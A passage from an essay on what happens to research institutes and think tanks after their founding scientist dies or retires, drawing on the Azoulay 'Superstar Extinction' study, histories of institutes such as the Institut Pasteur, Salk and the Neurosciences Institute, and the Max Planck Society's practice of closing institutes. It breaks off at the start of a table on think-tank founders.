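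This is an inference from ruling out other explanations, since nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as correlations. The funding result also fits a less psychological explanation, in which a scientist with many grants dies and newcomers can apply for the freed money.

Subfields did not always become more open to outsiders after the star's death. Outsiders' papers increased less in subfields whose members mostly wrote with one another, though the difference was not statistically significant. Where the star's co-authors sat on NIH panels, there was no detectable increase, compared with an increase of about 14 percent elsewhere. Only a small minority of subfields were in that position, so the evidence is limited, but it raises the possibility that a well-funded institute that remains loyal to its founder keeps outsiders from taking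 up the founder's problems.

The published article does not establish that eminent scientists should make way sooner, and the economists say in it that they cannot draw concrete policy conclusions. In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015, revised June 2018), they claimed that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They also discussed caps on funding for any one laboratory and awards to encourage senior scientists to wind down. The published article omits both the claim and the proposals.

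Stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect, and the estimate for older ones is small and imprecise. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the problem is scientists staying on into old age. A founder who retires at 75 may therefore leave much less of an opening than these averages suggest. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure can be useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work.

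### The institute can lose while the field gains

An institute consists largely of the founder's collaborators, so the first row of the table applies to it. Its output in the founder's field could fall by a fifth while the field as a whole does slightly better than before. A donor who wanted answers to the founder's questions might reasonably be content to see newcomers working on them, but one who wanted the founder's approach to continue would be disappointed, because the newcomers mostly did not build on it.

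The field gains only if enough of its work is done outside the founder's circle. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the total would turn negative once co-authors wrote more than about 29 percent of the papers, compared with 11 percent in these data. The percentages would surely change, but the calculation illustrates why a field with one dominant institute differs from yeast genetics. Medical schools in the United States employ more than 200,000 faculty members, many of whom could plausibly move into a neighbouring subfield. A young discipline with a few dozen researchers has no comparable pool of people to draw on.

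Together, the two studies suggest that many collaborators may stay productive after a star's death but move to other topics. Their papers in the star's subfields fell by 20.7 percent, while their overall output fell by only 5 to 8 percent. The comparison is loose because the samples and measures differ, and the larger figure shrinks when Azoulay and colleagues pool all of a star's subfields. An institute could likewise publish respectable work for years after its founder's death while gradually abandoning the problems it was set up to study.

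### From co-authors to an institute's staff

Most of the co-authors studied in *Superstar Extinction* were more independent than an institute's staff. More than half had led a major NIH grant of their own. On average, they had last published with the star more than nine years before the star's death, and only about 12 percent worked at the same institution. If their quality-adjusted publication rates still fell by 5 to 8 percent, researchers whose salaries come from the founder's grants would probably see a larger drop.

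Colleagues at the same institution lost no more than co-authors elsewhere, which seems to contradict this. But Azoulay and colleagues caution that this comparison combines the loss of the star's ideas, the loss of protection in contests over laboratory space, and whatever the institution did to compensate. A medical school can give a laboratory that has lost its star another senior colleague nearby, but a ten-person centre built around one scientist often can't. If the university tolerated the centre because of its founder, everyone there loses protection at once.

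The data also leave out some of the people an institute would worry about most. They cover only faculty members, so they miss administrators, technicians, and any postdoctoral researcher who gave up on science after the head of the laboratory died. On the other hand, although the co-authors' losses were permanent, an institute with its own budget can hire a new leader and replace other staff, so its output might recover even if that of the founder's original colleagues never does.

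Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to be more likely to take over in fields that need expensive equipment, because whoever controls the equipment decides who can work. Their closest test compared subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials with the rest. The effects were similar in size, but there were too few cases to be sure. The researchers expect change to come more smoothly in fields where people work alone or in very small groups. By that reasoning, an institute with a large laboratory can pass on something that outsiders cannot easily copy, whereas a philosophy centre or a think tank can pass on mainly its people, name and money.

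Neither study tracked whole institutes. *Superstar Extinction* drew its co-authors from a roster of medical school faculty that omits the Salk Institute and Rockefeller University, so it offers little direct evidence about independent research institutes. The evidence on those comes from the histories of individual institutes.

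## Which scientific institutes outlived the scientist they were built around?

The Institut Pasteur is still running 130 years after Louis Pasteur's death, whereas the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego closed its laboratories during the lifetime of its founder, Gerald Edelman. The outcomes at four other institutes fall between these two.

The histories of these six institutes can't show how often such institutes fail. Institutes that closed soon after losing their founder often had nobody left to write about them, so the well-documented ones probably fared better than average. Many of the accounts also come from the institutes themselves, and these tend to be more reliable about dates than about quarrels or money.

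| Institute | How it lost its founder | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Institut Pasteur, Paris | Louis Pasteur died in 1895 | Continues as an independent institute |
| Montreal Neurological Institute | Wilder Penfield retired as director in 1960 | Continues inside McGill University |
| Salk Institute, California | Jonas Salk died in 1995, when other people were already running it | Continues as an independent institute, after several short presidencies |
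| Linus Pauling Institute, California | Linus Pauling died in 1994 | Moved into Oregon State University in 1996 |
| Bureau of Applied Social Research, New York | Paul Lazarsfeld retired in 1969 and died in 1976 | Columbia University closed it and opened a new centre |
| Neurosciences Institute, San Diego | Gerald Edelman died in 2014 | Shrank before his death and closed after it |

### Paris: Pasteur's colleagues take over

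Louis Pasteur founded his institute in 1887, soon after his rabies vaccine had made him famous well beyond science. The institute bore his name and owed its reputation to him, but its research depended on other people too. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Pasteur Institute*, it had five departments, all working on microbes, under heads from different scientific disciplines. One of them was Émile Duclaux, a chemist who had studied with Pasteur and helped him refute spontaneous generation, the theory that living things can arise from non-living matter.

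Duclaux was an established scientist in his own right when he became director on Pasteur's death in 1895. The Société Française de Microbiologie (2024) calls him a pillar of the institute's creation and credits him with founding its journal, the *Annales de l'Institut Pasteur*. The French Academy of Sciences elected him in 1888 for work that improved the production of silk, wine and above all cheese.

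His deputy was Émile Roux. According to the Institut Pasteur's own account, *Émile Roux, savior of children*, Roux's diphtheria treatment of 1894 had reassured the ageing Pasteur that he had a worthy successor. That fits a little awkwardly with the fact that Roux did not become director until 1904, nine years after Pasteur died. He founded a hospital at the institute in 1900 and remained director until his own death in 1933. Men who had worked with Pasteur therefore ran the institute for 38 years after Pasteur's death.

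Roux's directorship is an odd example of the routinization of charisma. Weber expected followers to want a secure living once the leader had gone. Roux thought the honour of belonging to the House of Pasteur was worth more than money and used this to justify modest salaries, according to *The Pasteur Institute*, a history on the Nobel Prize's website. Some of Pasteur's charisma had passed to the institution, which helped keep wages low. Roux ran the institute with a slightly military sense of hierarchy. He had no family and spent his last fifteen years living in a room at the hospital, so modest pay was less of a hardship for him than for a colleague with children.

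The quality of research at the Pasteur Institute held up for at least the first generation after Pasteur. Élie Metchnikoff, who worked there, shared the 1908 Nobel Prize in medicine. But he had joined while Pasteur was alive, so the prize reflects Pasteur's recruitment as much as his successors' management.

Institut Pasteur's *Tribute to Louis Pasteur* (2025) reported that staff gathered in the Duclaux building in September 2025 to mark the anniversary of Pasteur's death, with the institute's president, Yasmine Belkaid, and the chairman of its board of governors. The institute's legal body and mission have both continued, but not all of that can be credited to the handover of 1895. A good succession can explain why an institute was healthy in 1905, but many other events had affected it by 2025.

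### Montreal: a retirement with time to prepare

The Montreal Neurological Institute depended on its founder, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, in more ways than the Institut Pasteur did. Penfield was both director of the institute and chair of the university department, so almost any important decision passed through him. In the early 1930s he had persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a separate building where surgeons and researchers could study the brain together, and it opened in 1934. The historian Michael Bliss reports in the Literary Review of Canada that Rockefeller administrators considered it one of the best projects they had ever funded.

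McGill, the host institution, was committed too. *Wilder Penfield, Sir Arthur Currie, and the Montreal Neurological Institute* (2018) accepts that the institute would never have existed without Penfield, but credits Currie, the wartime general who became McGill's principal, with an essential part that historians have mostly ignored. McGill's commitment showed in how it employed the institute's staff. Leblanc's *Wilder Penfield and Academic Neurosurgery in North America* (2023) describes how they held full-time university appointments and had their offices, clinics and laboratories in the building. Penfield wanted this arrangement so that they would put clinical research ahead of private practice. It also meant that their posts did not depend on his staying.

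Penfield gave up the directorship after a quarter of a century. The Neuro, as the institute is now called, dates the change to 1960 in its timeline *A storied history*, while Bliss gives 1959. Penfield's successor, Theodore Rasmussen, had trained at the institute before becoming professor of neurosurgery at the University of Chicago. Rasmussen returned in 1954, according to The Neuro's *Theodore Brown Rasmussen, MD*, and so worked alongside Penfield for five or six years before taking over.

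The next director, William Feindel, had a similar career. He also trained in Montreal, then founded a neurosurgery department in Saskatoon in 1955. He returned in 1959, around the time Penfield stepped down, and became director in 1972. Both successors therefore knew how the institute worked and had proved themselves somewhere outside Penfield's control.

The programme changed slowly. Penfield and his colleagues had developed an operation for epilepsy that began in the temporal lobe, the part of the brain near the ear, and surgeons worldwide adopted it. Rasmussen was also an authority on epilepsy surgery and built up a huge database of cases, so for the first twelve years the institute continued much of its earlier work. It changed more under Feindel, when the institute Penfield had built around the operating theatre also became a centre for brain imaging. The Neuro's *William Feindel, MD*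 credits him with introducing Canada's first CAT and MRI scanners and installing its first PET system, which tracks activity in the living brain.

The institute continued to attract funding. In 1965, five years into Rasmussen's term, it began to receive continuing support from an endowment created by Dorothy Killam, the widow of a Canadian financier. This income did not depend on donors' faith in Penfield. Under Feindel the institute doubled in size, according to the Canadian Medical Hall of Fame's *William Feindel, MDCM PhD*, adding a pavilion named after Penfield in 1978 and another in 1984.

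Later handovers were less orderly. The Neuro's *Former Directors* lists Donald Baxter from 1984 to 1992 and again from 2000 to 2002, with Richard Murphy, the first director on the list without a medical degree, in between. Baxter's return looks like a stopgap, but by then the institute was more than sixty years old and was having ordinary difficulty filling a senior post.

Much of this record comes from insiders. Feindel was the institute's historian and looked after Penfield's archive, and Leblanc works there. Bliss, an outsider, agrees that the institute has continued to flourish. It has survived in the sense that its mission and, on most accounts, the quality of its work have lasted. It had no independence to lose, because it had belonged to a university from the beginning.

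### The Salk Institute: laboratories without a settled president

The success of his polio vaccine allowed Jonas Salk to found his institute in California in the 1960s. Like Pasteur, he named it after himself, but thirty years later none of his old friends were ready to run it. In *Salk Institute, Unable To Retain A President, Struggles With Questions*, the journalist Bruce Bigelow reported that the institute had spent seven years trying without success to recruit and keep a leader.

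Brian Henderson came from a cancer centre at the University of Southern California and resigned abruptly after less than twenty months. Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, then led the institute for ten months and stepped down on 1 September 1995. Salk had died that June.

The searches had started going wrong years before Salk's death, so his death can't have caused the instability. Bigelow's headline points instead to uncertainty about what the institute's leader was supposed to do. Haveman and Khaire describe the same risk for founders' successors. Henderson said only that he was leaving because he wanted to return to his cancer research. Both explanations could be true, since an able scientist with a laboratory to go back to has less reason to put up with an ill-defined job.

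The Salk Institute stayed open despite short presidencies, probably in part because its senior scientists raised much of their own funding. The neuroscientist Stephen Heinemann, for example, held two NIH grants and had support from a private foundation, according to The Scientist's *Economy hits senior Salk prof*. A president's resignation would not have cancelled this funding.

Heinemann's later troubles show the limits of that protection, because his core funding was vulnerable to the stock market. His laboratory had shrunk over about a decade from more than 40 people to a dozen or so as he expected his grants to diminish. After the economy crashed, the institute halted all payments from the endowment behind his professorship. That endowment had covered his salary and 30 to 40 percent of his laboratory's running costs, and he could not cover his expenses without it.

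The Salk Institute told supporters in *Inside Salk* (2012) that private gifts had become essential because federal funding for basic research had fallen sharply, and it celebrated a $10 million gift from a Swiss-based drug company. Thirty years after Salk's death, the institute was still issuing its own audited accounts, for 2025 (Salk Institute, 2026). It had therefore kept its legal independence without the smooth succession that Montreal enjoyed, although years of failed searches may well have done harm that accounts would not record.

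### The Linus Pauling Institute: a founder's old university takes it in

Linus Pauling's institute was tied to one contested idea. Pauling had already won two unshared Nobel Prizes, for chemistry and for peace, when a letter from a vitamin C enthusiast in 1966 interested him in nutrition. He published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* in 1970. According to the institute's timeline, he founded it in 1973 with two colleagues, Arthur Robinson and Keene Dimick. It was first called the Institute of Orthomolecular Medicine, from Pauling's word for treating disease with substances that occur naturally in the body, but soon took his name.

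An institute built on its founder's fame and views is very vulnerable when the founder dies. A distinguished chemist hired from outside to replace Pauling would have lacked his fame and probably would not have shared his views on vitamins. The ideological magazines Haveman and Khaire studied had much the same problem replacing a zealous editor.

Pauling died in 1994, and two years later the institute gave up its independence. According to NCHPAD, an American centre for health and disability information, Oregon State University established the present institute in August 1996 under an agreement with the Californian one. Pauling had been an undergraduate at the university, and in 1986 he had promised it his papers, books and medals, which it regarded as a considerable coup. The collection ran to more than 400,000 items. So when the institute's trustees negotiated with the university, it already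 had an interest in Pauling's legacy, through ties he had formed himself.

According to the OSU Foundation's *Linus Pauling Institute Endowed Chair and Director* (1996), the trustees gave the institute's cash assets to the university's fundraising foundation as part of the move. The foundation used them to endow a professorship for the institute's director, and the state of Oregon matched the donation. Money that donors had given out of trust in one man would from then on support whoever held the chair, which comes close to Weber's idea of charisma attached to an office. The university also agreed to pay for facilities and overheads, and the Linus Pauling Institute tells potential donors that this leaves more of each gift for research.

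The research programme kept its subject but made more modest claims. The Californian institute had set out to advance orthomolecular medicine. Its successor studies heart disease, cancer, ageing and diseases of the nervous system, starting from the much less controversial premise that a good diet is the key to good health. According to the institute's own description, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Linus Pauling Institute*, it became one of the first two national centres of excellence for research on complementary medicine. That is a respectable credential, though many scientists doubted the worth of the field.

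In October 2011 the university opened a $62.5 million science centre named after Pauling. Tradeline's *Oregon State University Opens Linus Pauling Science Center* (2011) notes that the institute shares the building with chemistry researchers. Institutes absorbed by a university usually share space in this way. The institute has a secure home, and the university decides who else uses the building.

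Whether Pauling would have said that his institute survived him depends on what he most wanted to continue. The institute kept his name and his subject, but his conviction that large doses of vitamins could transform medicine was harder to pass on to a university department. A donor who had given money because of that conviction might have felt that the institute had changed its purpose as well as its location.

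### The Bureau of Applied Social Research: closed and copied

Paul Lazarsfeld, a Viennese mathematician who became one of the leading American sociologists, founded four research institutes by Sills's count (*Paul F. Lazarsfeld*, 1987). They were in Vienna, Newark, Princeton and finally at Columbia University in New York. The earlier ones show how completely an institute could depend on him. A colleague recalled that the Vienna centre ran mainly on ideas, nearly all of them Lazarsfeld's, and had almost no money. Two years after he left for the United States, it had the same deficit as when he left.

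In the Princeton project, the funding followed the scientist. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for a large study of the social effects of radio, with Lazarsfeld as director. When the foundation renewed the grant in 1939, it transferred the project to Columbia, where Lazarsfeld had a new post. The Columbia office took the name Bureau of Applied Social Research in 1944.

The Bureau was affiliated with Columbia but depended on external funds, according to Simonson and Archer's *The Bureau of Applied Social Research*. It had almost no core funding and relied on outside contracts, and its offices were makeshift throughout its life. Columbia's Rare Book and Manuscript Library's *Bureau of Applied Social Research records* (2025) lists early studies of tooth powder commercials, greeting cards, refrigerator buying and the restaurant at Bloomingdale's department store. Some of this work trained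 people and refined methods that the researchers also used to study elections and mass communication. Allen Barton, a former student of Lazarsfeld's, called him "an entrepreneur of intellectual conglomerates" who used one deficit-ridden project to support another.

The Bureau of Applied Social Research grew, and it was still large after Lazarsfeld retired from Columbia in 1969 and began travelling almost weekly to teach in Pittsburgh. By the mid-1970s it had an annual budget of more than a million dollars and employed over 100 people at any one time, about half of them full time. Its staff could evidently win contracts while he was teaching in another city, however much the bureau owed to his ideas.

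Lazarsfeld died on 30 August 1976. According to Sills, Columbia withdrew its support in 1977 and the Bureau closed, leaving its library to a new Center for the Social Sciences on the same campus. Columbia's archivists say the Center succeeded the Bureau in 1976. If they are right, Columbia very likely began planning the Center before Lazarsfeld died, and his death would not have triggered the change.

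Accounts of the closure also differ in tone. Barton wrote bitterly that the university demolished the Bureau to make way for a parking lot while putting up, three streets away, a centre with almost the same declared purposes as Lazarsfeld's. His *Paul Lazarsfeld and Applied Social Research* (1979) proposed that the Bureau's rise and fall would be best told as a play by Bertolt Brecht. Columbia's present social science institute gives a gentler account, quoted in SourceWatch's *Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy*, in which the new centre carried on the Bureau's legacy after Lazarsfeld's death and later took his name.

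Barton's account is more persuasive about what happened to the institute. Columbia chose to end the name and separate existence of an organization with a million-dollar budget, and calling that a legacy ignores the people who worked there. The official account is more persuasive about the subject, because Columbia kept doing empirical social research. Powerbase's *Bureau of Applied Social Research* records that the centre joined the present institute in 1999. It is less clear whether Lazarsfeld had been protecting the Bureau. Columbia may have tolerated an untidy, underfunded operation for his sake, or it may have wanted to reorganize its social sciences anyway and only got round to it in the 1970s.

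This case falls between absorption and the last row of the earlier table, where only spin-offs and ideas remain. The Bureau's ideas spread widely. Its researchers developed the focused interview and the panel method, which involves questioning the same people several times to see how their opinions change. In 1983, six years after the Bureau closed, Lazarsfeld's former students headed social research at all three of the largest American television networks.

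### The Neurosciences Institute: decline before death

Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on the structure of antibodies, founded the Neurosciences Institute in 1981 on the campus of Rockefeller University in New York. His theory of the brain, which he called neural Darwinism, holds that experience selects among groups of nerve cells, roughly as natural selection works on organisms. According to the institute's own history, the theory guided much of its work. Edelman was also president of the foundation that raised the money, according to Church's *Nobel laureate and longtime faculty member Gerald Edelman dies at 84*. The institute depended on him through five of the six channels, and soon through its relationship with its next host as well.

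In 1991 the institute announced that it would move to the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego. It then had 22 fellows and scientists and a budget of $2 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prestigious Brain Research Group to Relocate in S.D* (1991). Less than 15 percent of the money came from government grants, and foundations and private donors supplied the rest. For some years Edelman had chaired the outside board that evaluated Scripps's science.

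Scripps and Edelman explained the move differently. A vice-president of Scripps told the newspaper that money was not the reason, because the institute would pay a fair market rent, and that Edelman had seen science shifting towards the West Coast. Edelman later recalled, in Web of Stories' *The importance of the Neurosciences Institute*, that he could no longer raise funds in good faith without conflicting with Rockefeller's own needs. He also had an offer of enough money to put up new buildings. His explanation is more convincing, since he did the fundraising. Any privately funded centre inside a university may face the same problem when its founder and the university's president seek money from the same donors.

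The institute moved into its new buildings, including a much-admired concert hall, in 1995 and added laboratory research to its theoretical work. At its largest, it had about three dozen scientists with doctorates. Its finances were never secure. Edelman had hoped that private, unrestricted gifts would free his staff from cautious grant committees, but he mostly failed to raise enough.

In October 2012 the Neurosciences Institute moved to rented offices in the nearby village of La Jolla, ended its experimental work and left its buildings to Scripps. The institute's history describes this mildly as a move to new quarters where "a vigorous theoretical research program continued". Fewer than six scientists with doctorates remained. The foundation's tax filings, summarized in ProPublica's *Neurosciences Research Foundation Incorporated*, support the view that the institute was in decline. The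 filings cover only the fundraising foundation, but the institute received its funding through it.

| Year to June | Contributions | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $5,416,250 | $38.8 million |
| 2012 | $3,538,894 | $41.8 million |
| 2013 | $1,076,731 | $41.2 million |
| 2014 (Edelman died in May) | $1,287,061 | $41.8 million |
| 2015 | $437,281 | $41.6 million |
| 2016 | $127 | $1.0 million |

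Contributions fell by 80 percent between 2011 and 2013, while Edelman was still alive. They dropped by another two-thirds in the first full year after his death, and the year after that they amounted to $127. The remaining donors had probably been giving to Edelman personally and stopped when he died, but most of the income had already gone by then.

The foundation almost certainly did not have the large reserve for a successor that its net assets suggest. In the year to June 2015 it earned $836 in investment income on assets of more than $41 million, so very little of that total can have been in interest-bearing accounts or shares. Net assets fell by about $40 million the following year, far more than that year's deficit of $541,380. The fall looks more like an accounting entry, such as writing off or transferring something the foundation could not easily sell, than like spending. ProPublica's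 summary does not give the cause.

No new director had the chance to run the institute while it was in good health. Einar Gall, its research director in 1991, was later president of the foundation. The foundation last paid salaries in the year to June 2018, when the institute closed. It still existed in 2022, with Gall as its unpaid president, $708,565 in assets and $1,150 in income for the year.

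## Should an institute end when its scientist leaves?

The Neurosciences Institute shrank for years before it closed. The Max Planck Society, a German organization with 85 research institutes, treats closure as an ordinary outcome when a director retires. It may instead appoint a successor or change the institute's subject, and it decides case by case.

The practice follows from the Harnack principle, the Society's rule of building an institute or department around an outstanding scientist. If the scientist was the reason for the institute, their retirement raises the question of whether to keep it.

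### Choosing the director first

The principle comes from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which began in 1911 with money from industrialists and bankers and with the emperor as its patron. According to the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*, its founders wanted research in the natural sciences that would complement universities and academies. Its first president, the theologian Adolf von Harnack, held the post for nearly twenty years, during which the number of institutes rose to more than thirty, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adolf von Harnack*.

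In a 1928 speech in Munich, Harnack said that the director was so central that one could say the Society chose a director and built an institute around him. Laitko (2015), in *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen*, traces all the popular versions of the principle to that sentence. In 1930 Friedrich Glum, the Society's general director, made it sound more like a rule, saying that the Society should first find the outstanding man and then build. Two years later the physicist Max Planck, who had succeeded Harnack, called the director the soul of the institute and master in his own house, free to decide which problems it took up.

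Laitko observes that the principle converts authority based on reputation into authority based on position. Weber called this kind of change the routinization of charisma. The Society begins it when it appoints a scientist, whereas most founder-centred institutes put it off until the founder is about to leave. The director has great freedom, but the post belongs to the Society and returns to it when the director leaves.

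The historian Rudolf Vierhaus proposed in 1989 that people stop using the term "Harnack principle", because nobody could define it strictly and the Society had always weighed many arguments before founding an institute. Harnack's sentence also concerns only how an institute begins. Leendertz (2015) reports in *Die Politik der Entpolitisierung* that the Max Planck Society, which succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society after the Second World War, first closed institutes in the 1970s. By then its budget was growing much more slowly, and it could open new institutes mainly by closing or converting old ones. Tight budgets therefore explain planned closures at least as much as Harnack's principle does.

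### What happens when a director retires

Many institutes have several directors, each with a department, so a retirement often affects only part of the institute. The Society's procedure has four main elements, though their order can vary:

1. Outside scientists review the institute, normally every three years, with a broader review every six. The Max Planck Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023) allow for reviews every two years while an institute is in transition.
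2. The Society's scientists in related fields discuss what should follow, sometimes years before the director leaves.
3. The director reaches the statutory retirement age and becomes an emeritus member, as the Max Planck Society's *Scientific Members and Emeriti* describes.
4. The Senate, a central decision-making body, appoints a new director whom internal and external experts have assessed, or closes the department or the whole institute. The Max Planck Society's *Senate* lists both among its powers.

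A successful appointment can still end the old research programme, because directors decide for themselves how to spend their budgets. The post and its funding continue, but that would be little comfort to a founder who wanted disciples to carry on the work.

The Max Planck Society has changed the subject of its Göttingen site twice. The two directors of its Institute for History, Otto Gerhard Oexle and Hartmut Lehmann, retired in 2004. The Society could not find internationally renowned scientists to replace them, so its Senate closed both departments and chose a new subject, social integration in culturally mixed societies. The institute for that subject dates from 2007. After three director's posts there fell vacant, the Society again chose a new direction. According to its *Expanding research on inequality and conflict*, the Society renamed the institute and appointed the sociologist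 Steffen Mau to begin the change.

In 1996, staff of the Institute for History demonstrated against a proposal to close it. The institute survived but lost its departments once both directors had gone, which suggests that a unit is much easier to close when no eminent scientist is there to defend it.

The best historical figures on closures come from Leendertz, who reports that the Society closed 20 departments and institutes between 1972 and 1984 and reassigned about 550 of its roughly 10,000 posts. The number of institutes fell from 49 in 1970 to 45 in 1975, then rose to 54 by 1985. These figures can't show how often a retirement led to closure without the number of directors who retired in the same years.

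### The Starnberg institute

The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1967 he proposed an institute to study how science was changing the conditions of human life. It opened in 1970 in the Bavarian town of Starnberg as the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Living Conditions in the Scientific-Technical World.

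Leendertz used the Society's archives to reconstruct what followed. The Society had tailored the institute to Weizsäcker's own interests, and from the start it considered closing the institute when he retired. Executives from the chemical industry had opposed creating it, and some members of the Senate worried about its politics and its breadth. Weizsäcker's department eventually covered war prevention, the economics of developing countries, the environment, research on science itself and the foundations of quantum theory, a range that nobody else was likely to cover.

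The philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas joined as second director in 1971. According to the Max Planck Society's *Jürgen Habermas*, many people opposed his appointment because of his political stance. The Senate approved every other appointment at that meeting unanimously in an open vote, but it voted on his by secret ballot, with 14 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions.

In 1975 the two directors asked for a third director to run a department of economics. They needed someone to supervise the institute's economists and hoped the appointment would also guarantee the institute's survival after Weizsäcker retired in 1980. Reviewers thought the institute was already in danger of falling apart and did not want the appointment to settle its future indirectly. Some of the Society's leaders also thought the proposed candidate was too left-wing. The request failed in 1976.

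The debate over Weizsäcker's department began the following year. Only its research on science fitted with Habermas's work, and in 1979 the Senate decided to close the department and turn the rest of the institute into one for social sciences. Habermas was to run it with Ralf Dahrendorf, director of the London School of Economics. The conservative press complained of a Marxist fortress, while the institute's supporters suspected the Society of silencing critical scientists. Dahrendorf declined in May 1979. Habermas drew up another plan with two new directors, but only one, the psychologist Franz Weinert, accepted.

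Habermas resigned in April 1981. The University of Munich had refused him an honorary professorship for a second time, more for political than for scholarly reasons, according to Leendertz. After long hesitation, he had also dismissed four members of Weizsäcker's former staff, who were now suing. He feared that they would win and did not feel able to run an institute with them in it. Weinert, the only director left, told the Society that morale at the institute was deeply damaged and that press coverage had made it almost impossible to recruit good scientists. The Senate voted in May to close the institute.

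The Society meant to close one half of the Starnberg institute and keep the other, but it lost both, so Starnberg is not an example of a planned ending that worked. Weizsäcker had recruited people for a programme that only he could hold together, so when he retired, a colleague who had a different programme had to dismiss them.

The Society kept doing social science, though. It created an institute for psychological research in Munich for Weinert, and in 1984 the Senate unanimously approved a new institute in Cologne under the sociologist Renate Mayntz. The planning commission nearly reversed the Harnack principle by discussing research fields first and avoiding discussion of people. It also insisted on basic research with established theories and methods, which left little room for Weizsäcker's questions about the dangers of science.

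### Reasons to plan an ending

The most straightforward argument for closure is that a research body with a fixed budget will eventually have no money for new fields if it keeps every institute it opens. The Society also closes units when universities have widely taken up their research, and such units may no longer add much. Closure may also open the field to outsiders, as a star scientist's death can, though perhaps less so when the scientist is already near retirement.

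A planned ending also prevents an institute from continuing under a famous name while doing mediocre work. The Society could presumably have found somebody to run the history departments in Göttingen, but a weak appointee might have held the post for decades. Some insiders would rather see an institute close before it declines. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, remarked that the institute did not outlive its time.

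Jan Philipp Reemtsma has argued for closing his own institute. He sold his shares in his father's cigarette company and used part of the money to found the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, which studies violence and became famous for an exhibition on the crimes of the German army in the Second World War. He still pays most of its costs. The institute will close in 2028, when its director, Wolfgang Knöbl, retires. According to the taz newspaper report *Reemtsma-Institut vor der Schließung*, Reemtsma believes any apparent continuation would only be closure by other means. He also rejects relying on project grants because he thinks the institute would lose its independence.

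The Hamburg case shows that an institute can replace its founder as leader and still depend on him. Knöbl has been director since 2015, but Reemtsma still provided the money and made the decision to close the institute. At his sixtieth birthday, Reemtsma had said that the institute's successful history should continue after he stopped playing an active part. He may be right that a weaker institute would misuse the name, but some researchers who used its work disagreed. According to NDR's *Großer Verlust*, the Islamic studies scholar Reinhard Schulze called the closure a bad idea and wanted institutional reform instead.

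### What closure destroys

A rule that every institute must close when its scientist leaves would have closed the Institut Pasteur in 1895 and the Montreal Neurological Institute in 1960. Rasmussen could build his database of epilepsy cases partly because he took over a working institute with its patients and surgeons. A new institute with the same budget would have taken years to assemble a comparable team. Research that follows the same people or places for decades is especially hard to restart, because nobody can go back and collect data for the missing years.

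Closure can also cut off questions before other people see their importance. Historians at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science find many of Starnberg's concerns surprisingly topical, including the social responsibility of science and the human transformation of the planet. They are judging with forty years of hindsight, and their view does not show that Starnberg's researchers would have made progress on these questions. But the Society's test for closing a department is whether universities have taken up its field, and this would have been a reason to keep Starnberg open, since its approach was still unusual.

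Closing an institute harms its staff most. The director retires with a reputation intact, but a 45-year-old researcher who has spent fifteen years on the director's programme may have no obvious next job. People in roughly this position brought the lawsuit at Starnberg. In Hamburg, somebody leaked Reemtsma's decision to close the institute, and staff first learned of it from a newspaper instead of their works council. The closure will also affect the institute's publishing house and journal, and therefore authors who never worked there.

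A known closing date can also damage an institute before it arrives. Ambitious young researchers have little reason to join a department that will close in three years, and the best researchers already there have good reason to leave early. A planned closure could therefore cause much the same decline it was meant to prevent.

These objections are strong against closing an institute automatically, but weaker against deciding at each retirement whether to continue it. The Max Planck Society's practice is closer to the second approach. It can still go badly, as it did at Starnberg, where people read every appointment as a political move and it was hard for anyone to judge the research on its merits.

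### Why a parent body matters

The Max Planck Society can close institutes because it keeps their posts and money. Most of its institutes are not legally independent, and the Society continues when one of them ends. It reassigned 550 posts between 1972 and 1984, about 5.5 percent of its total, whereas an independent institute that closes loses all its posts at once.

Stable core funding also makes closure less necessary because it lets an institute change subject instead. Arturo Zychlinsky, a Max Planck director, told de Knecht that a scientist who relied on external grants could never switch topics drastically (*A different kind of excellence*, 2018). Grant committees want to see a record in the field, which somebody changing fields doesn't have.

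The parent body also needs some protection from government. If a ministry could take the savings from every closure, the parent would have good reason to keep even its weakest institutes open. Balcar (2024), in *Die MPG in ihrer Zeit*, notes that an alliance of German research organizations helped limit politicians' influence over opening and closing institutes.

However, a parent body can keep a closed institute's posts without keeping the people who held them. Starnberg's budget could pay for new institutes in Munich and Cologne while some of its former staff were in court. A parent body limits the harm that closure does to research as a whole, but the institute's staff also need help, such as long notice, time to finish their projects or a transfer to another institute.

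A parent body is also unlikely to promise that an institute's work will continue. Before 2015 Reemtsma had talks with the Max Planck Society about taking over the Hamburg institute. By his account, the Society would not commit to continuing the research on violence or the collaboration between sociologists and historians, or even to keeping the name, so he would have been paying for what was effectively a new institute. The Society had good reason to refuse, since it needs the freedom to change an institute's subject to renew itself. For Reemtsma that freedom defeated the purpose of the gift, and he chose to close the institute.

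## What happened to think tanks known by one founder?

Think tanks have little of the equipment that helps a laboratory outlast its founder. They mostly produce reports and advice, which readers may want largely for the founder's opinions, so a successor with different opinions changes what the think tank offers.

The Earth Policy Institute, a small environmental group in Washington, had about $2.0 million in assets at the end of 2013, but its equipment was worth only $53,808. Gifts and grants supplied 94 percent of its income, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq, a website that profiles American charities. The filing's account of the year begins with a newspaper article on water shortages by the institute's founder, Lester Brown. The newspaper's editor wrote a second article based on a conversation with him. Reporters went first to Brown, though his colleagues were also covered,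 including in Forbes and The Economist for a study of bike-sharing schemes.

A think tank's reputation, money and agenda tend to depend on one another. Press coverage of the founder reassures donors, and their money pays staff to develop the founder's ideas. The table compares four founders, one of whom started two institutes.

| Institute | How the founder left | Who followed | Income and staff | Message |
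|---|---|---|---|---|
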